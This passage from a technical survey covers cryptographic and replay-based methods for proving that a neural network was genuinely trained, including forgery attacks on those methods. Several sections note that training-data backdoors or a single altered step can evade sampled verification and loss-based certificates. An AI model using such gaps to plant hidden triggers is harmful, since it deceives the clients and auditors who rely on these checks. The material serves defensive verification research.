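Exact replay protects only the steps that the verifier checks, and a forger can still choose a convenient starting point or invent training data. Several schemes use cryptography to remove these choices. These schemes don't rely on gradients being hard to invert, although most still make assumptions about how much computation training takes.

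### Fixing the data and the date in advance

A commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the value together with some random characters. The hash reveals almost nothing about the value, and its publisher can't later substitute a different value without finding a collision. Making or checking a commitment requires hashing the data once, which takes far less computation than training.

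A Merkle tree lets a prover commit to many items with a single hash. The prover hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show later that a checkpoint was among the items, the prover reveals the checkpoint and one hash from each level of the tree below the root. For the 7,800 checkpoints of the ResNet-20 log, this takes 13 hashes, or 416 bytes with SHA-256.

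In the 2021 protocol, the owner publicly timestamps the log so that any thief's log will have a later date. The owner only needs to publish the root of a Merkle tree, and a court can then favour the earlier log even if both pass verification. This works only if the owner registers first. An employee who copied the final weights and registered a forged log before the owner did would have the earlier date. Dates also don't help in outsourced training, where there is no rival log and the client wants to know whether the worker did the training.

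### Deriving the starting weights from the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, addresses a harder problem than proof-of-learning, called proof of training data, in which the prover has to show which data produced a model. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who use less computation than honest training, but a proof-of-training-data protocol should stop forgers who use any feasible amount. A solution would also serve as proof-of-learning, because the size of the dataset shows how much computation the training took.

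In their protocol, the prover doesn't choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both come from a seed:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover picks. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the data order. The verifier repeats the calculation from the hashes of the examples and rejects the log if its starting weights don't match the result.

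Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, and therefore all the starting weights and the order of the examples. This defeats Zhang and colleagues' trick of arranging random starting values to lie close to the final weights W_T. A forger also can't design an example to push particular weights towards W_T, because the weights it will update depend on the example itself. The seed also stops a thief from training to a copy of W_T with renumbered neurons and then reversing the renumbering, because the renumbered starting weights wouldn't match the seed.

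The forger can try many seeds, but in the random oracle model no search works better than guessing at random, and guessing helps little because nearly all random starts are about equally far from W_T in a network with as many weights as ResNet-20. If the starting weights are normally distributed, the closest of the 4.3 billion starts that r allows is only about 1% closer to W_T than the average one.

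A distant starting point would still work if training from it happened to reach W_T. Choi and colleagues argue informally that, with the data fixed, training almost never does. The 64 neurons of a hidden layer can be numbered in about 10^89 ways. The usual random starting weights favour no numbering, so training is equally likely to end at any renumbered copy of its final weights. If all these copies are far apart, the chance of ending near a particular one is at most 1 in 10^89.

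The argument fails when the copies coincide. Choi and colleagues give the example of training data that drives all the weights to zero from any start. The argument also fails for linear models, which end up in about the same place wherever they start. Choi and colleagues leave open what would guarantee that the copies stay apart in a deep network. The argument also assumes the data is fixed, but a forger might look for a dataset that draws the weights to W_T from almost any start, with the data in any order. The evidence against this is again that the few published attempts to steer deep networks with invented data didn't reach their targets.

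### Testing for traces of the data

A prescribed order helps only if the verifier can check that the prover followed it. Rerunning every stretch of training would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily fits recently seen examples better than others. They define a model's memorization of an example as its average loss on unseen validation data minus its loss on that example. From one checkpoint to the next, memorization should rise most for the data used in that interval.

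The verifier samples examples from the data claimed for a stretch of training and counts how many rose by more than the median for the whole training set. If the prover had used other data, each sampled example would have an even chance of being above the median. With 100 examples, the chance of finding 70 or more above it would be about 1 in 25,000.

The tests require four sets of losses, each on a sample of 1% of the data. A loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the computation used for training. Rerunning some random stretches of training, and any that look suspicious, adds to the verifier's total.

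On a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, the tests detected checkpoints placed along a straight line, logs made by joining two runs, and stretches where the prover had skipped some of the data. They couldn't detect undisclosed extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test, although adding 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of a different kind, moved the weights noticeably further than usual. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that smaller additions to a few stretches, such as copyrighted texts or examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), would escape notice.

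The hash makes the seed hard to manipulate, but the memorization test depends on a pattern that the researchers observed in language models. The pattern faded near the end of training in the smallest model, which had 70 million weights, but stayed clear in a model with a billion weights. A forger who knew about the test could train each false checkpoint briefly on the data claimed for it. Because the verifier samples at random, the forger would have to do this for most of the data. That would take most of the computation of honest training, unless there is a quicker way to produce the same pattern.

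### Recomputing steps exactly

When the verifier reruns a stretch of training, it must still accept small errors caused by hardware noise. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the trainer compute with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's result to 32 bits. The noise affects only the last digits, so rounding usually removes it.

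Rounding fails when a value lies close to the boundary between two rounded values. To one decimal place, 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 and 0.2501 rounds to 0.3, so a tiny difference becomes a large one. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, three types of graphics processor produced identical weights throughout training of a ResNet-50 image classifier and fine-tuning of a GPT-2 model. Rounding to 32 bits without the records did not keep the weights identical. Coarser rounding did in these tests, but it slowed training.

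The auditor repeats the entire run, and both sides build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. As long as one auditor is honest, any cheating that changes the weights will be detected. A dishonest trainer can influence only the few rounding choices that the auditor copies.

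Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times, so checking takes at least as much work as training. The rounding records for ResNet-50 took about 91 megabytes per step, roughly the size of its 23 million weights, or about 7 terabytes over 100 epochs. For GPT-2 they took 18 megabytes per step, which Srivastava and colleagues report is more than 140 times smaller than a saved copy of the model. Their saved copy, at 2.78 gigabytes, is about six times the size of the 32-bit weights alone, so the records are about 25 times smaller than the weights. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

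*Verde* (2025) gives the same training job to several servers, so the total computation is at least twice that of a single run. A referee settles disagreements between the servers. To ensure that honest servers get the same results, *Verde* introduced RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every kind of hardware.

The company behind RepOps, Gensyn, has since used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe four rules that make every step identical, bit for bit, on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors and on ordinary processors:

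- Add numbers in one fixed order.
- Round after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, since some chips combine the two and round once.
- Treat extremely small numbers as zero, because some chips do this anyway.
- Compute each random number from the seed and its position, so that it doesn't depend on how the chips share the work.

Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for each of the roughly 85,000 steps, and anyone can replay a step on a single device. At the training cluster's per-chip speed, replaying one step on one H100 processor would take about 22 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take about 3.6 years. They therefore hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. A backdoor added in one step would be discovered only if somebody checked that step.

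They estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as well-optimised ordinary training, not counting the hashing, which added about six seconds per step. With hashing, their six machines processed 169,400 tokens (pieces of text) per second, while the ordinary software processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. They also trained with 8-bit whole numbers to save time, which made the model's predictions slightly worse.

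Making training repeatable on one kind of hardware should add less overhead. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case where fixing the order of additions reduced matrix multiplication speed by about 20%. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading language model, made its whole training system deterministic.

Exact replay defeats the infinitesimal-update attack in every stretch that the verifier replays. But a verifier who replays a random tenth of the steps has only a one in ten chance of catching a single false step.

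### Chaining checkpoints with watermarks

*PoLO* replaces recomputation with a chain of hashes. Deng and colleagues divide training into stretches called shards. During each shard, the trainer adds a term to the loss to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that the verifier can extract from the weights. Each watermark comes from a hash of some of the previous shard's weights and settings, so the trainer can't know which pattern to embed until that shard is finished.

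The verifier extracts the watermark from each checkpoint and compares it with the hash of the previous checkpoint. This requires neither the training data nor any training. Deng and colleagues report that it takes 1.5% to 10% as much computation, in one place compared with training and elsewhere compared with older verification methods. If the second comparison is the correct one, checking would take even less computation.

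The hashes prove only the order of the watermarks. They don't show that the trainer used real data between one watermark and the next. The protection against forgery comes from how much work it takes to remove the owner's watermarks and embed new ones without ruining the model. Deng and colleagues tested two forgery attacks, which took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of honest training. At the lower end, an attack that was 10% more efficient would take fewer resources than honest training.

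They also assume that attackers want only profit, and that a model without a valid watermark can't earn any. This might hold in a regulated marketplace, but they exclude grey markets and internal theft.

### Tying training to a new block

Blockchain designers have a different reason to verify training. Bitcoin's hash puzzles use a great deal of electricity and have no use outside Bitcoin. A proof of useful work would replace them with computation that somebody wants. In this case, miners, the participants who add blocks of transactions, would train models.

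The work has to depend on the new block. Otherwise a miner could submit a stolen model, or post a training task they had already solved and collect the reward. They could also reuse old work to support a different version of the transaction history. A hash puzzle prevents all this because changing the block changes the puzzle.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes an early solution by Ball and colleagues (2017) that uses the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Given two lists of vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to find a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. The system mixes fresh randomness into the task, so a miner who already knows the answer still has to do the computation. The guarantee of work still rests on the assumption that nobody finds a much faster algorithm for the problem. That assumption is precise and researchers can test it, but there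 is no comparable statement about the least computation needed to train a given network.

Many proposals avoided checking the computation and rewarded the best model instead. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) reviews these designs. In one, miners submit hashes of their models before the system releases the test data, so nobody can tailor a model to the test. But nobody can predict how much training a given accuracy takes, so the system can't control the time between blocks.

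Competition also wastes work. Suppose five miners each have 20 units of computing power and all train on the same task. Only the winner's 20 units produce anything useful. The losers' work adds nothing to the chain, so an attacker needs just over 20 units to rewrite its history, compared with over 100 under Bitcoin's rules.

Cao and colleagues instead give the miners different tasks and turn each stage of training into a lottery ticket:

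1. The miner drafts a block that includes the previous block's hash, the miner's identity, new transactions and a hash of the current weights.
2. A hash of the draft determines the order of the training data for the next stage.
3. The miner trains for one stage.
4. If a hash of the new weights and the previous block's hash falls below a target, the draft becomes a valid block.

A thief who put their own identity in the draft would get a different data order, and so different weights. Other miners check a block by rerunning a single stage. With a success rate of 1 in 20,000, one valid block is evidence of about 20,000 stages of training. Hash puzzles take little computation to check for the same reason, but ordinary proof-of-learning lacks this feature. The advantage shrinks if all 1,000 miners in a network have to check every block, since together they rerun 1,000 stages.

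In a simulation with made-up workloads and no actual training, up to 86.8% of the computation went into finished models. Stopping to check blocks weakens the honest majority, because an attacker building a secret chain doesn't have to stop. By the paper's formula, an attacker with about 43% of the computing power could overtake the others if a block is produced every 17.3 stages and takes four stages to download and check. In an ideal hash-based system, the threshold is 50%.

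The design assumes that nobody can find the weights at the end of a stage without doing the full training. Other participants don't check how the miner obtained the weights at the start of that stage, so a miner could submit specially chosen ones. For example, in a network with ReLU activations, the miner could choose weights that switch off every hidden neuron. Training would then change little except the output layer's biases, and the miner could try many variations with far less computation than honest miners use. The miner might lose the reward after later checks on the rest of the task, but the block would remain valid under the paper's rules.

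The scheme also needs exact reproducibility. Cao and colleagues suggest requiring the same software or comparing only the most significant digits. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, different processors agreed once enough digits were dropped, but a longer run or a larger network could still produce a value so close to a rounding boundary that the processors would round it differently.

### Making cheating unprofitable

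*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proposes a scheme that allows some cheating to go undetected but aims to make it unprofitable. The seed for the training run comes from earlier blocks in the blockchain. The prover publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and the verifier then picks a few stages at random and reruns them.

Suppose the reward is 150, honest training costs 100, and the verifier checks ten stages. A prover who skips a tenth of the stages saves 10 but has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing. Even without a fine, this prover loses about 38 on average, compared with a profit of 50 for honest work. The paper proves that, without fines, the number of stages to check has to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of stages. With a fine comparable to the reward, checking a fixed number is enough.

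Verifiers also need a reason to check the proof. If provers never cheat, a verifier can save money by approving everything, and then cheating becomes profitable again. The paper calls this the verifier's dilemma. As a remedy, the prover trains some stages with one of two alternative seeds and keeps the choice of stages and seeds secret. Verifiers earn extra for identifying these stages and the seed used in each, which they can do reliably only by rerunning them. But a prover can disguise a false stage as one of these, so a check now catches it only half the time.

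The guarantee covers provers who want to earn the reward with less work. It offers little protection against a saboteur who gains from altering a single stage, because a few random checks will usually miss the change. A fine set to match a block reward may also not deter someone who wants to claim a stolen model worth millions. The paper suggests adding such gains to the reward in its calculations, which would require larger rewards or fines.

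### Proving the training steps themselves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover commits to a dataset and a model and proves that a stated training algorithm turns one into the other. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives three requirements for its proofs, which cover XGBoost, a method based on decision trees:

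- An honest prover can always produce a valid proof.
- Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the algorithm yields the model.
- The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

Such proofs can be quick to check because a random test can expose an error in a long calculation. Suppose a prover claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector v, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C·v, which takes 3 million multiplications in total. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, a wrong C almost never passes.

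Proof systems use more complex tests of the same kind and combine them with commitments, which stop the prover from changing the numbers after learning which test to expect. For training, the prover must express the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update as equations that such tests can check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that provers can then fold the proofs of all the steps into one certificate for the whole run.

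A cryptographic proof has no threshold that a cheater could exploit, and it doesn't rely on checking a sample of steps. A false statement passes only with negligible probability unless somebody breaks the cryptography. But producing the proof takes far more computation than training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving inference because training takes many steps, each depending on the one before, and often involves randomness.

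| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 262,144 examples | Logistic regression with 1,024 inputs | 72 seconds, not counting preparation |
| One step on 16 images | Simplified VGG-11 classifier, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Small adapter for a language model | 16.8 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Adapter twice as large | 31.2 seconds |

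Srivastava and colleagues report the logistic regression figure for Garg and colleagues' 2023 system. The VGG-11 figure is for Kaizen, a 2024 system. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for Kaizen and report that their own replay method takes 6 seconds per step, including the audit. At 15 minutes per step, proving one epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would take about a month. Deng and colleagues report that the prover also needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

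The adapter figures come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the trainer adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed, so there is much less to prove. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take about 47 hours if the prover handled them one at a time. The final proof for a whole run is 4.1 megabytes, and a court or client can check it on a laptop in 0.18 seconds, so the honest prover does nearly all the computation.

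### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof of correct training shows that the prover knows a run that leads to the model. It doesn't show that the prover found that run first, or that the run took as much computation as the owner's. For a linear model, a thief can invent one example that moves the weights from zero to the stolen values in a single training step. That step is computed correctly, so a zero-knowledge proof of it would be valid.

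The terms of the statement therefore matter as much as the cryptography. If the statement allows any starting weights, a thief can start from the stolen ones. If it leaves out the optimiser's starting state, the thief can invent a momentum that takes random starting weights to W_T in one step. If the data is secret, the verifier also can't notice that it looks invented.

Combining the methods closes some of these gaps. The statement being proved can require the starting weights and data order to come from a hash of the dataset, and the owner can register the commitments on a dated record. The proof would then rule out false training steps, conveniently chosen starting weights and later claims to the same trained weights. It would still not rule out a dataset that takes the prescribed starting weights to W_T with less computation than the owner used, because hash functions cannot determine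 whether training allows such a dataset.

These methods also don't stop a thief from honestly training a new model on the stolen model's answers. The new weights are different, so the owner's earlier commitment doesn't match them.

### Certifying the result instead of the effort

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for clients who care more about how well a model works than about how it was made. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on it. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't adjust the model to the test. The auditor can also ask about accuracy on a task or differences in performance between groups.

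The proof covers only the forward pass, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens of text. For one with 13 billion, it took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, so these times are not for a complete end-to-end proof.

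This certificate contains no evidence that the prover trained anything, although it is called a zero-knowledge proof of training. A thief with the stolen weights can produce the same certificate as the owner with the same few minutes of computation, so it is useless in an ownership dispute. It suits a client who ordered a model with a certain performance and doesn't mind if the worker found a way to reach it with less computation.

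Such a client still risks accepting a sabotaged model. A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger barely affects the loss on ordinary text, so a model containing one can still receive a good certificate. A proof of every training step on agreed data would reduce this risk by showing that the worker had added nothing else, but producing one for a model with billions of weights still takes far too much computation.
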